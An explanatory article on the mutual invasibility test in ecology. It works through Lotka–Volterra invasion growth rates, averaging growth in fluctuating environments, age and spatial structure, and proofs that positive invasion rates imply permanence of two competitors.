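# Invasion growth rates and mutual invasibility as a test for stable coexistence

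## What does the mutual invasibility test ask?

Two species that live in the same place and need the same food, light or space limit each other's population growth. Over many generations, one may drive out the other, or both may persist. The mutual invasibility test is one of the most widely used ways to predict which will happen. For each species, ecologists ask whether a few individuals would multiply in a place where the other species is already established. If both species would, ecologists expect both to persist.

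### Co-occurrence and coexistence

Finding two species in the same meadow does not show that both can persist there. Siepielski and McPeek (2010), in *On the Evidence for Species Coexistence*, call species "coexisting" only if they can persist together indefinitely, and "co-occurring" if they merely live in the same place. Species can co-occur without coexisting for several reasons. One species may be slowly dying out. The two may be so alike that neither has an advantage, in which case their shares of the community change at random until one reaches zero, which can also take a very long time. Or one may be a sink population, which loses more individuals than it produces but can survive as long as migrants keep arriving from better habitat.

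Corn salad (*Valerianella locusta*), for example, is an introduced annual plant that grows alongside a close native relative in remnants of oak savanna. A botanist walking through would record both species. But *A native annual forb locally excludes a closely related introduced species*, which links a short experiment to population projections, concludes that the native plant excludes corn salad wherever the two compete directly. Corn salad seems to persist only because conditions vary from place to place or from year to year.

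Siepielski and McPeek thought that their colleagues had neglected this distinction. Of 323 field-based studies that drew conclusions about coexistence, they found only seven that had tested in any way whether the species could increase when rare. A difference between two species helps them coexist only if it changes how each population's growth responds to crowding, so that a species does better when it is rare than when it is common. Most differences don't do this, but researchers usually found some difference and credited it with keeping both species in place. Siepielski and McPeek concede that they sorted the papers partly by subjective judgment, and that many researchers may have written "coexist" when they meant only "co-occur".

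Broekman et al. (2019) define stable coexistence as the long-term persistence of competing species, each of which can recover after being reduced to low density. Usage varies, and in *A practical guide to characterising ecological coexistence*, Clark, Shoemaker and colleagues (2025) distinguish between recovery from small disturbances and recovery from large ones, which is more demanding. The mutual invasibility test concerns recovery from large disturbances.

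### Growth rates and the Lotka–Volterra equations

Population density is the number of individuals (or sometimes their total mass) per unit of area or volume. A population's per-capita growth rate is its growth per unit of time divided by its size. For example, a herd of 200 deer that gains 10 animals in a year has a per-capita growth rate of 0.05 per year, and so does a herd of 2,000 that gains 100. A population is at equilibrium when its gains and losses balance, so its density stays constant and its per-capita growth rate is zero. A species' carrying capacity is the equilibrium density it reaches without its competitor.

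The standard model of two competitors carries the names of Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra, who worked on such equations in the 1920s and early 1930s. It has one equation for each species:

$$\frac{dN_1}{dt} = r_1 N_1 \, \frac{K_1 - N_1 - \alpha_{12} N_2}{K_1}$$

$$\frac{dN_2}{dt} = r_2 N_2 \, \frac{K_2 - N_2 - \alpha_{21} N_1}{K_2}$$

The left side of the first equation is the rate of change of species 1's density. $N_1$ and $N_2$ are the densities of the two species, $r_1$ is the per-capita growth rate species 1 would have with no crowding, and $K_1$ is its carrying capacity. The fraction on the right is the share of that capacity left after species 1 takes up $N_1$ of it and species 2 takes up $\alpha_{12} N_2$.

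The competition coefficient $\alpha_{12}$ converts individuals of species 2 into equivalents of species 1. At 0.5, two individuals of species 2 reduce the growth of species 1 as much as one more individual of species 1 would. Above 1, adding an individual of species 2 reduces that growth more than adding one of species 1. The coefficient in the second equation, $\alpha_{21}$, gives the effect of species 1 on species 2 and can be quite different, as when a tall plant shades a short one but is barely affected by it.

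Suppose that $K_1$ is 1,000, $\alpha_{12}$ is 0.5, and 400 individuals of species 1 live alongside 600 of species 2. The 600 competitors slow species 1's growth as much as 300 more of its own individuals would. The effective total is therefore 700, which is 300 below $K_1$, so species 1 grows at 0.3 of its uncrowded per-capita rate. If $r_1$ is 0.2 per year, the per-capita growth rate is 0.06 per year, and the population of 400 is growing at that moment by about 24 individuals a year.

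Some authors write the same model without carrying capacities. *Les Houches Lectures on Community Ecology* (2024), for instance, gives each species one coefficient for its effect on itself and another for its competitor's effect on it. The carrying capacity is then the uncrowded growth rate divided by the self-effect. Both versions leave out weather and any explicit food supply, and both assume that every additional individual lowers per-capita growth by the same amount, whether the population is small or large. Real populations often violate that assumption, which affects how reliable the test is.

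### The test and its four results

The species already in place is the resident. It has had time to settle into its long-run behaviour, which may be an equilibrium, a regular cycle, or irregular fluctuation with steady statistics. In each case its average per-capita growth rate is zero, because a population with a positive average would grow without limit and one with a negative average would die out. Hofbauer and Schreiber prove this for a broad class of models in *Permanence via invasion graphs* (2022).

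The invader is the rare population whose growth is being tested. It need not be hostile or foreign, so a native wildflower that returns to a field after a drought counts as an invader. The invasion growth rate is the invader's long-run average per-capita growth rate while it is too rare to affect the resident.

Under the mutual invasibility test, two competitors coexist stably if each has a positive invasion growth rate when the other is resident. In the literal version that Siepielski and McPeek describe, an ecologist removes one species, waits until whatever remains has settled into its new long-run behaviour, puts a few individuals back, and watches whether they consistently increase. The ecologist then repeats this with the species' roles swapped, so there are four possible results.

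| Species 1 invades when species 2 is resident | Species 2 invades when species 1 is resident | Usual interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Stable coexistence |
| Yes | No | Species 1 excludes species 2 |
| No | Yes | Species 2 excludes species 1 |
| No | No | Founder control: the species established first keeps the other out |

This interpretation holds exactly for the Lotka–Volterra equations. It can fail under other forms of competition, for instance when a species' population can grow only above a minimum size.

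Both species can invade when crowding mainly affects a species' own members, because the resident, being common, then mostly limits itself and has little effect on the invader. *The Invasion Criterion* (2019), a review of the idea's spread through ecology, gives the condition as stronger competition within species than between them. This is a good rule of thumb but slightly too simple for the Lotka–Volterra model, in which the two species may also differ in how well they do overall. The derivation in *Les Houches Lectures on Community Ecology* requires at least one of the species to compete with itself more than with the other, which means that at least one of the two competition coefficients in the equations above must be below 1. Whether that is enough depends on how evenly matched the species otherwise are.

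For example, plants alter the soil they grow in, partly through the microbes they feed, and the altered soil helps or harms whatever grows there next. *Incorporating the soil environment and microbial community into plant competition theory* gives the invasion conditions for two plants that compete equally for space. Plant A can invade where plant B dominates if B's soil is worse for B than for A, and vice versa. So if each plant spoils the soil mainly for itself, both can invade and both persist, but if each improves it mainly for itself, neither can invade.

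In that last case the Lotka–Volterra equations still have an equilibrium with both species present, but it is unstable to the slightest disturbance, so which species wins depends on history. Bacteria can behave similarly. In *Inhibitory interactions promote frequent bistability among competing bacteria*, 51 per cent of the pairs with an inhibitory interaction were bistable, meaning that they had two possible end states and the starting mix determined which one they reached. Among pairs without inhibition the figure was 34 per cent, so inhibition cannot be the only route to founder control.

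### Where the test came from

Much of the test's appeal is that an observer doesn't need a complete list of the things that limit a rare species to see whether it increases. Experiments by the biologist Georgii Gause in the 1930s popularized the principle that species must differ in their needs to coexist. Simon Levin gave it a general mathematical form in 1970: for a large class of models, the number of species that can coexist stably at equilibrium cannot exceed the number of limiting factors, meaning independent influences on growth such as nutrients or predators. Using this result in nature requires identifying those factors, which Levin himself expected to be extremely difficult. Clark and colleagues describe invasion growth rates as one of two ways that ecologists found to avoid this difficulty.

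The early papers had narrower aims. In 1967, Robert MacArthur and Richard Levins asked how similar competing species can be. They placed species along a single scale, such as the size of food they eat, and calculated how far apart two species must be for a third to invade between them. In a 1974 paper, Joan Roughgarden also studied how tightly species can pack, particularly how competition weakens as species become less alike, using coral reef fish as an example.

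In 1978 Michael Turelli asked whether a variable environment limits how far the needs of two species can overlap. Where conditions vary at random there may be no fixed equilibrium to examine, but a theorist can still calculate how fast a species grows when rare. Barabás, D'Andrea and Stump (2018), in *Chesson's coexistence theory*, credit Turelli with introducing invasion analysis to ecology, whereas Hofbauer and Schreiber begin with MacArthur and Levins. The difference is probably one of emphasis, since MacArthur and Levins's 1967 argument already depends on whether a newcomer can get in. Turelli called the idea a heuristic criterion and pointed out that nobody had yet proved it valid as a test for stable coexistence. In 1989 Chesson and Ellner, in *Invasibility and stochastic boundedness in monotonic competition models*, proved it valid for a class of models in which two species compete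 in a randomly varying environment.

Peter Chesson came to the subject from predator-prey theory, and his 1978 article examined how variability affects it. From the 1980s on, he studied competitors, using invasion growth rates to classify the ways fluctuations over time and differences between places can allow species to coexist. Ecologists now call this work modern coexistence theory.

Evolutionary theorists also use invasion growth rates. In adaptive dynamics, which models evolution as a series of small mutations, the resident is a population with some trait $x$ and the invader is a rare mutant with trait $y$. The mutant's growth rate in the environment that the residents create is its invasion fitness, written $s_x(y)$. The mutant dies out if this rate is negative and can spread if it is positive, though it may still die out by chance while it is rare. Theorists usually want to predict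 where evolution leads as each variant is replaced by a slightly better one. Sometimes, however, two variants can each invade the other, and the population keeps both. This is mutual invasibility between variants of one species rather than between two species.

### Why low density

Johnson and Hastings (2022), in *Resolving conceptual issues in Modern Coexistence Theory*, justify the mutual invasibility test on the grounds that environmental fluctuations will eventually make any species rare. A species that cannot increase from rarity will therefore not persist, however well it does in ordinary years.

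The main alternative is to work out whether a community returns to equilibrium after a very small disturbance. MacArthur popularized this approach for competing species, and it remains in use. However, a community that recovers from every small disturbance can still be moved by a large one, such as a fire or an epidemic, into a state from which one of the species never recovers. Turelli argued that where large disturbances are common, it is more informative to check whether species can grow when rare.

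Rarity also simplifies the problem. A few invaders have no noticeable effect on their surroundings, so the theorist can take the resident's behaviour as given and follow only the invader.

The invader's density must not be too low, however. In a population of five, a few accidental deaths can cause extinction whatever the average growth rate. Ecologists call this kind of chance demographic stochasticity. Barabás and colleagues therefore take low density to mean far below the resident's density but still high enough for such accidents to play no significant part. A dozen animals released into a forest may well be too few to meet this definition, in which case a positive invasion growth rate gives them a chance of establishing but doesn't guarantee it.

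## How is an invasion growth rate calculated?

In the Lotka–Volterra model, the calculation takes a few lines of algebra because a resident on its own settles at its carrying capacity. If the weather or the resident's population size keeps changing, the invasion growth rate is an average over the conditions the invader meets, and the result depends on which kind of average is used.

### The Lotka–Volterra case

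Suppose that species 2 is the resident and species 1 the invader. Dividing the first Lotka–Volterra equation by $N_1$ gives the per-capita growth rate of species 1:

$$\frac{1}{N_1}\frac{dN_1}{dt} = r_1 \, \frac{K_1 - N_1 - \alpha_{12} N_2}{K_1}$$

The resident is at its carrying capacity, so $N_2$ equals $K_2$. The invader is so rare that $N_1$ is practically zero. With these two values, the right side becomes the invasion growth rate of species 1, and swapping the subscripts gives the rate for species 2:

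$$r_1\left(1 - \frac{\alpha_{12} K_2}{K_1}\right) \qquad\qquad r_2\left(1 - \frac{\alpha_{21} K_1}{K_2}\right)$$

The fraction in the first bracket is the share of species 1's carrying capacity that the resident takes up. If this share is below 1, there is room left and the invader increases. The uncrowded growth rate $r_1$ affects only how fast the invader increases, not whether it does.

Suppose $K_1 = 1{,}000$, $K_2 = 800$, $\alpha_{12} = 0.9$ and $\alpha_{21} = 0.6$. The 800 residents of species 2 count as 720 individuals of species 1, which leaves 28 per cent of species 1's capacity free, so species 1 invades at $0.28\,r_1$. When species 1 is the resident, its 1,000 individuals count as 600 of species 2, which leaves 25 per cent of species 2's capacity free, so species 2 invades at $0.25\,r_2$, and both rates are positive.

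If $r_1$ is 0.2 per year, species 1 starts out growing at 0.056 per year. At that pace it doubles about every 12 years and needs about 41 years to go from 5 individuals to 50. Strictly, the formula holds only at zero density, but with 10 invaders present the rate is still $0.27\,r_1$. Later the invader begins to crowd itself and to push the resident down, and growth stops when each species exactly fills its own capacity:

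$$N_1 + 0.9\,N_2 = 1000 \qquad\qquad 0.6\,N_1 + N_2 = 800$$

The solution is about 609 individuals of species 1 and 435 of species 2.

If $\alpha_{21}$ rises to 0.9 and nothing else changes, the 1,000 residents of species 1 suppress species 2's growth as much as 900 of its own individuals would. That exceeds species 2's carrying capacity, so its invasion growth rate falls to $-0.125\,r_2$. Species 1 can still invade, so it excludes species 2.

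With $\alpha_{12}$ at 1.5 and $\alpha_{21}$ at 1.0, the invasion growth rates are $-0.2\,r_1$ and $-0.25\,r_2$, so the system shows founder control. The unstable joint equilibrium is at 400 of each species. Starting from 450 of species 1 and 360 of species 2, species 1 grows and species 2 shrinks. Starting from 350 and 440, the reverse happens.

The monograph *Stochastic individual-bases models* (2026) calculates the same quantity as the invader's birth rate, minus its death rate, minus the competition it suffers from the residents at equilibrium. Its theorem that two types coexist stably when both rates are positive agrees with the examples here. However, the proof rules out any joint equilibrium when either rate is negative. The equilibrium at 400 of each type is a counterexample to that step, but it doesn't contradict the theorem because it is unstable.

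Ecologists often combine the two conditions into one. Both rates are positive when $K_1/K_2$ lies between $\alpha_{12}$ and $1/\alpha_{21}$, with $\alpha_{12}$ as the lower bound. Multiplying all three quantities by $\sqrt{\alpha_{21}/\alpha_{12}}$ gives $\rho < \kappa_1/\kappa_2 < 1/\rho$. Here $\rho = \sqrt{\alpha_{12}\alpha_{21}}$ is the niche overlap, which measures how strongly the species compete with each other relative to how strongly each competes with itself, and $\kappa_1/\kappa_2 = (K_1/K_2)\sqrt{\alpha_{21}/\alpha_{12}}$ is the fitness ratio, which measures how unevenly matched they are. In the first example the overlap is 0.73, and the ratio of 1.02 is within the allowed range of 0.73 to 1.36. Raising $\alpha_{21}$ to 0.9 narrows the range to between 0.90 and 1.11 and raises the ratio to 1.25, which is outside it. In the third example the ratio is again 1.02, but the overlap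 is 1.22, so no ratio could satisfy the inequality, because it would have to be both above 1.22 and below 0.82. The inequality makes it easy to see that similar species must be evenly matched to coexist, but Johnson and Hastings warn that it applies only to pairs of species with dynamics like these. They also prefer to call the ratio "competitive advantage", because biologists already use "fitness" for the invasion growth rate.

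### Good years and bad years

For species that breed once a year, ecologists usually work with a yearly growth factor, which is next year's population divided by this year's. Suppose an invader's factor is 2 in good years and 0.45 in bad years, and the two kinds of year are equally common. One good year and one bad year together multiply the population by 2 × 0.45, or 0.9, so it shrinks over time even though the average factor, 1.225, is above 1. After ten of each, in any order, 1,000 individuals have become about 349.

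The ordinary average misleads because growth factors multiply. Their logarithms add, so the right quantity is the average logarithm:

$$\frac{\ln 2 + \ln 0.45}{2} = \frac{0.693 - 0.799}{2} \approx -0.053$$

This corresponds to a yearly growth factor of 0.949, the geometric mean of 2 and 0.45, so the population shrinks by about 5 per cent a year in the long run.

The figure of 1.225 correctly describes average growth across many populations. If a thousand populations each had their own independent run of good and bad years, their average size would be expected to grow by 22.5 per cent a year, reaching about 58 times the starting size after 20 years. Most of the individuals would then belong to a few populations that had unusually many good years, while the typical population would have shrunk by about two thirds. An ecologist who wants to know what happens to one population over many years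 needs the average logarithm.

Averaging the logarithms of growth factors, rather than the factors themselves, can change which strategy does best. *Geometric‐Mean Fitness Does Not Correspond to Long‐Term Survival Probability* (Okabe, Yoshimura and Ito, 2025) revisits an example in which a species can place its offspring in two habitats. In the richer habitat, the growth factor is 1.2 in two years out of three and 0.7 in the third. In the poorer one it is always 0.98, so a population living only there would slowly die out. Placing all offspring in the richer habitat gives the highest ordinary average, 1.033. But the average logarithm is higher when about 15 per cent go to the poorer habitat, at 0.0035 instead of 0.0027, because the population then shrinks less in bad years. As the title suggests, the average logarithm doesn't determine the chance of survival, which depends partly on luck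 in small populations.

When fluctuations are small, the long-run rate is approximately the mean growth factor minus 1, minus half the variance of the factor (*Coexistence in spatiotemporally fluctuating environments*, 2022). Factors of 1.1 and 0.9 have a mean of 1 and a variance of 0.01, so the population declines at about 0.005 per year even though the good and bad years seem to cancel. For factors of 2 and 0.45, the approximation gives −0.075 instead of −0.053, so it gets the sign right but is too inaccurate to be much use otherwise. *On geometric mean fitness* uses a similar correction to argue that the genetic type with the highest average growth factor need not take over a population.

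### The general definition

An invader's growth depends on the number of residents it meets as well as on the weather, and the resident's numbers may themselves be changing. The general recipe is to let the resident run without the invader until it shows its long-run behaviour, record how much time it spends in each state, and average the invader's per-capita growth rate over those states. Hofbauer and Schreiber write this as

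$$r_i(\mu) = \int f_i(z)\,\mu(dz)$$

Here $z$ describes all the conditions at one moment, such as the resident's density, the food supply and the season. The function $f_i(z)$ is the per-capita growth rate that species $i$ would have under those conditions. The weighting $\mu$ is the share of time that the resident and its surroundings spend in each state $z$.

The formula comes from the logarithm of the invader's density, which changes at a rate equal to the invader's per-capita growth rate. Over a long period, the total change in the logarithm is the sum of those rates, and dividing it by the length of the period gives an average over time. By the ergodic theorem, this equals an average over states, with each state weighted by the share of time spent in it. If the resident is at equilibrium, all the weight is on one state and the average reduces to the Lotka–Volterra formula. If the resident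 cycles, the average covers one full cycle.

*On the persistence regime for Lotka-Volterra in randomly fluctuating environments* (2016) treats a harder case, in which the environment switches at random between two conditions. After each switch, the resident's density moves toward a new carrying capacity, which it may not reach before the next switch. The average must therefore include all the densities the resident passes through. If neither species can invade in this model, one of them dies out, and chance determines which.

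An invasion growth rate is a Lyapunov exponent, the average exponential rate at which a very small change to a system grows or fades. Here, the change is the arrival of a few invaders. Metz, Nisbet and Geritz (1992), in *How Should We Define ‘Fitness’ for General Ecological Scenarios?*, found that theorists working on seemingly unrelated problems had for years implicitly used the same measure of this kind, the growth rate of a mutant that starts out rare. *Stochastic Persistence in Infinite Dimensions* (2026) extended the definition to populations spread over continuous space, which have a density at every point instead of a single number.

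Residents can shape the conditions an invader faces. In *Coexistence and Extinction in Flow-Kick Systems*, Schreiber (2025) models laboratory cultures of two bacterial strains. Whenever a culture reaches a set density, the experimenter dilutes it and switches to the other of two antibiotics. Suppose each dilution is tenfold, strain A grows at 0.4 per hour under the first drug and 0.02 under the second, and strain B grows at 0.1 under both.

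When A is resident, the culture takes about 6 hours to grow back under the first drug and 115 under the second. A few cells of B, growing at 0.1 per hour throughout those 121 hours, multiply about 178,000-fold, and the two dilutions together reduce them a hundredfold. The natural logarithm of B's net growth, averaged over the two transfers, gives an invasion growth rate of 3.74 per transfer. When B is resident, the culture takes 23 hours to grow back under each drug, and the same calculation gives A a rate of 2.53 per transfer.

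Each strain can therefore invade the other, although A's growth rate, averaged over the two drugs, is twice B's. When A is the resident, it does so badly under the second drug that the culture spends most of its time under that drug, where B has the advantage. If the experimenter instead switched drugs after fixed, equal periods, A would exclude B. Multiplying each strain's average growth rate by a typical duration would miss the resident's effect on how long the culture spends under each drug.

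### Why a resident's own rate is zero

The same formula must give zero when applied to the resident, because a settled population has an average growth rate of zero. In the Lotka–Volterra case, a newcomer identical to the residents has the same carrying capacity and a competition coefficient of 1, so its growth rate is $r(1 - K/K) = 0$.

For a resident that fluctuates, the average per-capita growth rate over a period of length $T$ is

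$$\frac{1}{T}\ln\frac{N(T)}{N(0)}$$

If a population always stays between 100 and 10,000, the ratio inside the logarithm is always between one hundredth and 100, so the logarithm is never further from zero than about 4.6. Over 1,000 years, the average growth rate is therefore within about 0.0046 per year of zero, and this limit shrinks as the period lengthens. Hofbauer and Schreiber's proof uses only the times when the system returns close to an earlier state, which it does repeatedly once it has settled into its long-run behaviour.

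Because a persisting resident's logarithmic growth averages zero over time, theorists can sometimes calculate an invader's growth rate without following the resident's fluctuations in detail. In *On a stochastic Ricker competition model*, Högnäs (2013) studies a model in which the logarithm of the resident's growth factor is $r(1 - N/K)$ in each generation. For this to average zero, the resident's average density must be $K$. With $K$ at 1,000 and $r$ at 2.36, for example, the population alternates between about 365 and 1,635, and the average is 1,000. If an invader's logarithmic growth falls linearly as resident density increases, its average growth rate is the same as if there were always 1,000 residents.

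Using the resident's average density to calculate the invader's growth rate can give the wrong answer if the relationship between them is curved. Suppose that the logarithm of an invader's growth factor is $0.5 - 0.4\,(N/1000)^2$, so the harm to the invader rises faster than resident density $N$. With a steady 1,000 residents, the logarithm is 0.1 and the invader increases. If the resident population instead alternates between 365 and 1,635, the logarithm averages about −0.06 and the invader declines, even though the average resident density is still 1,000.

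Schreiber applies the zero-rate rule to Lotka–Volterra competitors that suffer regular disturbances. Suppose that in the first example, where $\alpha_{12}$ is 0.9 and $\alpha_{21}$ is 0.6, a fire kills half of each species every ten years. This subtracts $\ln 2 / 10$, or 0.069, from each species' average yearly growth rate. Let $r_1$ be 0.2 per year and $r_2$ be 0.1 per year.

When species 1 is resident, its growth between fires must offset its losses to them, so $0.2\,(1 - \bar N_1/1000)$ must equal 0.069, where $\bar N_1$ is its average density. This gives $\bar N_1$ of about 653. Species 2, as invader, then grows at an average of 0.051 between fires and loses 0.069 to them, so its invasion growth rate is −0.018. Without fires it would have been 0.025. Species 1 still has a positive invasion growth rate, 0.087, so it excludes species 2. The fires kill the same fraction of both species,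 but the slower-growing one takes longer to recover. The sign of species 2's invasion growth rate therefore depends on $r_2$, which it did not in the undisturbed model.

### Age and space

So far we have assumed that all individuals have the same prospects. In a population with juveniles and adults, the change in total numbers can be badly misleading at first, because it depends on how many invaders start in each stage. Suppose that, in the presence of the resident, each adult invader raises 1.5 juveniles a year, 30 per cent of juveniles survive to become adults the next year, and 70 per cent of adults survive. After a year, ten adults become 22 individuals (15 juveniles and 7 adults), while ten juveniles become three adults.

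From either start, the population settles to about 58 per cent juveniles and then multiplies by 1.107 each year. The natural logarithm of that factor, 0.10, is the invasion growth rate. The factor is the dominant eigenvalue of the matrix of birth and survival rates, so it can also be calculated directly from the matrix.

If birth and survival rates vary from year to year, each year has its own matrix. The growth rate when rare is then the Lyapunov exponent of a long random product of these matrices, as in *Invasion speeds for structured populations in fluctuating environments* (2010). In general, averaging the logarithms of each year's eigenvalue doesn't give this rate, because each year starts with the mix of ages produced by the year before. Theorists usually simulate a long sequence of years and measure the average growth of the total population.

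Space has a similar effect. Suppose that an invader multiplies by 1.4 a year in one patch and by 0.8 in another, and that a tenth of the individuals in each patch then move to the other. The invaders build up in the better patch until four fifths of them live there, and the population as a whole then multiplies by 1.28 a year, which is more than 1.1, the average of the two factors. If half of the individuals in each patch moved each year, the invaders would be spread evenly and the population would multiply by 1.1.

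Barabás and colleagues separate these two contributions by writing the total growth rate, for a landscape with no migration in or out, as the average of the local growth rates plus the covariance between local growth and local density. The covariance is positive when the invader concentrates in places where it grows well, and it accounts for the extra 0.18 in the example. A field worker who measured growth only in randomly chosen spots would miss the covariance.

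Johnson and Hastings add the condition that the mix of ages and places must settle much faster than the invader's numbers grow. Otherwise the invader may stop being rare before its growth rate steadies, and there is no single number to report. They recommend checking this in simulations by plotting a summary of the population's structure, such as the fraction of juveniles, against its total density.

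### When the rate exists

An invasion growth rate is well defined only if the invader leaves the weighting $\mu$ unchanged. The calculation therefore assumes that the invader is infinitely rare relative to the resident. It also assumes that the invader population contains infinitely many individuals, so that it cannot die out by chance.

The invader can then experience every kind of year in proportion to how often it occurs, however long that takes. Johnson and Hastings point out that this becomes unrealistic over very long periods. In the model, enough good years can make up for any run of bad ones, but a real population might go extinct before they come.

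The resident must also have a single long-run pattern. If it could settle into either of two states, the invader might have a different growth rate in each, and the test could give two answers. A steady trend in the environment prevents the average growth rate from converging, because conditions keep shifting in one direction.

A slow trend may matter little if the invader's fate is clear long before conditions change much. Johnson and Hastings give the example of microscopic algae in a lake, which probably take at most a couple of years to invade, while climate change affects them over decades. An ecologist can reasonably ignore climate change in this case if the conclusion applies only to the near future. By contrast, they imagine a maple species whose invasion growth rate converges only after 500,000 years, by which time today's model of the forest would poorly describe how the trees grow.

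## Why does growth from rarity guarantee coexistence of two competitors?

An invasion growth rate describes a population only while it is rare. Once the invader is common enough to reduce the resident population, conditions change, and the invader could in principle increase for a while and then collapse. For two competitors, mathematicians have proved that this cannot happen if both invasion growth rates are positive and a few assumptions hold. The property they proved is called permanence.

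### Permanence and local stability

A community is permanent if there is some positive density that every species eventually stays above, from any start with all species present. Jansen and Sigmund (1998), in *Shaken not stirred*, add an upper limit and write the condition for each species $i$ as

$$a < \liminf_{t\to\infty} N_i(t) \le \limsup_{t\to\infty} N_i(t) < A$$

The two middle terms are the lowest and highest levels that the species keeps approaching in the long run. The positive constants $a$ and $A$ must be the same for every starting state, although a species that starts very rare may take longer to rise above $a$. Schuster, Sigmund and Wolff introduced the idea in 1979 while studying hypercycles, loops of self-replicating molecules in which each helps the next copy itself. Other mathematicians developed the idea independently and called it uniform persistence.

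The common lower limit matters because without one, random disturbances can drive populations extinct. In the simplest Lotka–Volterra model of a predator and its prey, in which crowding slows neither species' growth, both populations cycle forever and neither dies out. But the size of the cycle depends on the starting densities, and some cycles come arbitrarily close to zero, so there is no common limit. Jansen and Sigmund point out that random disturbances would make the populations drift from one cycle to another until they reached densities at which extinction was certain.

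The older approach is to check whether a community recovers from very small disturbances, which requires only a locally stable equilibrium. Jansen and Sigmund attribute this notion to physicists and engineers. They think it suits a control mechanism or a mixture of chemicals better than an ecosystem, which may have no steady state to return to.

A community can have a locally stable equilibrium without being permanent. Suppose a population of density $x$ becomes $2.5x^2/(1+x^2)$ in the next generation, because individuals at low density have trouble finding mates. If it starts above 0.5, it settles at 2 and recovers from every small disturbance there. If a disaster reduces it below 0.5, it dies out. Biologists call this a strong Allee effect.

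A community can also be permanent without a stable equilibrium. Suppose two competitors each follow the model Högnäs studied, with a carrying capacity of 1,000, an $r$ of 2.36 and a competition coefficient of 0.5 in both directions. Each can invade the other, at a rate of 1.18 per generation. Their joint equilibrium, at about 667 individuals each, is unstable, and both populations end up alternating between about 243 and 1,090. Densities in other permanent communities fluctuate chaotically.

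Schreiber (2006), in *Persistence despite perturbations for interacting populations*, matches each kind of stability to a kind of disturbance. Permanence is equivalent to persistence despite rare large disturbances, which may cut a species to any nonzero fraction of its density but leave the community time to settle before the next one. Persistence despite frequent small disturbances requires only an attractor with all species present, a state or set of states to which the community returns after a small push. Every permanent community has such an attractor, but so does the population with the Allee effect.

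### The two-species argument

Picture the two densities as a point on a graph, with species 1 on the horizontal axis and species 2 on the vertical. On the axes, at least one species is missing. To prove permanence, it is enough to show that every trajectory that comes close to an axis moves away again, and that one lower limit applies to all of them. The proof tracks a single quantity, a weighted product of the two densities:

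$$P = N_1^{\,p_1} N_2^{\,p_2}$$

The product $N_1^{p_1} N_2^{p_2}$, where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are any positive numbers, is zero when either competitor is absent and positive otherwise, so it roughly measures distance from extinction. Its logarithm, $p_1 \ln N_1 + p_2 \ln N_2$, changes at a rate equal to the weighted sum of the two per-capita growth rates.

If at least one of two Lotka–Volterra competitors is absent, the system can settle in only three states: neither species present, species 1 alone at its carrying capacity, or species 2 alone at its carrying capacity. The table gives the growth rates in each state for an example with $K_1 = 1{,}000$, $K_2 = 800$, $\alpha_{12} = 0.9$, $\alpha_{21} = 0.6$, $r_1 = 0.2$ and $r_2 = 0.1$ per year.

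| State | Growth rate of species 1 | Growth rate of species 2 | Growth of $\ln P$, both weights 1 | Growth of $\ln P$, weights 1 and 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty habitat | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| Species 1 resident | 0 | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.25 |
| Species 2 resident | 0.056 | 0 | 0.056 | 0.056 |

When one species is resident, it contributes zero to the weighted sum, and the invader contributes its invasion growth rate times its weight, which is positive. In the empty habitat, both species grow, so both contributions are positive. The weighted sum is therefore positive in every row, for any positive weights.

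The choice of weights matters for a predator and its prey. A predator starves in an empty habitat, so its growth rate in the first row is negative, and the prey needs enough weight for its positive rate to offset the predator's negative one. With three or more competitors, one missing species can have a negative growth rate while another has a positive one, and suitable weights may not exist even when some missing species can always invade.

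The product need not rise at every moment. Suppose species 1 has overshot its carrying capacity and stands at 1,500, with a single individual of species 2 per unit area. Both species are then declining, and $\ln P$ falls at about 0.11 per year. As species 1 drops back toward 1,000, species 2 begins to increase, and after about 22 years the product has returned to its starting value and is still rising. A Lyapunov function is a quantity that always moves in one direction along a trajectory. This product is an average Lyapunov function, which rises only on average over a long enough period, and Hofbauer showed in 1981 that such a function is sufficient for permanence.

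The rest of the proof extends this result from the axes to the region beside them. A trajectory that starts close enough to an axis stays close to the corresponding trajectory on the axis for any chosen length of time, so if $\ln P$ grows on average along the axis, it also grows nearby. Because the densities are bounded, there is a narrow strip along both axes where, from any starting point, $P$ multiplies by at least a fixed factor above 1 within a fixed maximum time. Since $P$ is small throughout the strip, it cannot keep multiplying there forever, and the trajectory must leave.

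The trajectory may later come back, but per-capita growth rates are limited too, so $P$ can fall only by a limited factor during one waiting time before it has to recover. $P$ therefore has an eventual lower limit $m$ that does not depend on where the trajectory starts. With both weights equal to 1 and both densities below $A$, neither density can then stay below $m/A$, the lower limit that permanence requires, because the other would have to exceed $A$ to keep the product above $m$.

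The converse also holds, apart from technicalities. Hofbauer and Schreiber note that if there is a resident community at which every missing species has a negative growth rate, then at least one species dies out from some starting points where all species are present. Two competitors that satisfy the assumptions are therefore permanent only if both invasion growth rates are positive.

A small error in the equations does not change the conclusion that the two competitors coexist, because strictly positive invasion growth rates stay positive when the model changes slightly. Permanence is not always this robust. In 2004 Hofbauer and Schreiber found sets of models in which permanent and extinction-prone cases are so thoroughly mixed that an arbitrarily small change can turn one into the other, contrary to Jansen and Sigmund's conjecture that typical permanent systems would stay permanent under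 any small change. Schreiber expects this behaviour in, for example, a five-species food web whose chaotic subcommunities replace one another in a cycle that two competitors cannot form.

Similar results hold for populations that change in discrete time steps. In *Relative nonlinearity and permanence*, Kang and Chesson show that uniform invasibility, a stronger condition than ordinary invasibility, implies permanence in such models of two-species competition and predation. In the work on regularly disturbed populations that includes the antibiotic example, Schreiber proves permanence for the map that takes the community from one disturbance to the next.

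### What the proof assumes

The community must be closed to immigration, so that an absent species stays absent. Schreiber calls this the "no cats no kittens" principle. This condition excludes sink populations, which depend on migrants.

The densities must also stay bounded. This excludes Lotka–Volterra models in which the species help each other so strongly that they grow without limit. If both competition coefficients are −1.5 and the carrying capacities are equal, each species can invade the other, but both populations become infinite within a finite time. No real populations do this, so the assumption mainly excludes unrealistic models.

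The guarantee requires that no invasion growth rate be exactly zero, as it is for two identical competitors, because a zero rate doesn't determine whether a rare species will increase or decline. In the Lotka–Volterra example, raising $\alpha_{12}$ to 1.25 makes the residents of species 2 exactly fill species 1's carrying capacity, so species 1 has an invasion growth rate of zero. If $\alpha_{21}$ is 0.6, a few individuals of species 1 slowly decline because they crowd themselves more than they relieve competition by reducing species 2. If $\alpha_{21}$ is 0.9, the relief is greater than the crowding and they slowly increase.

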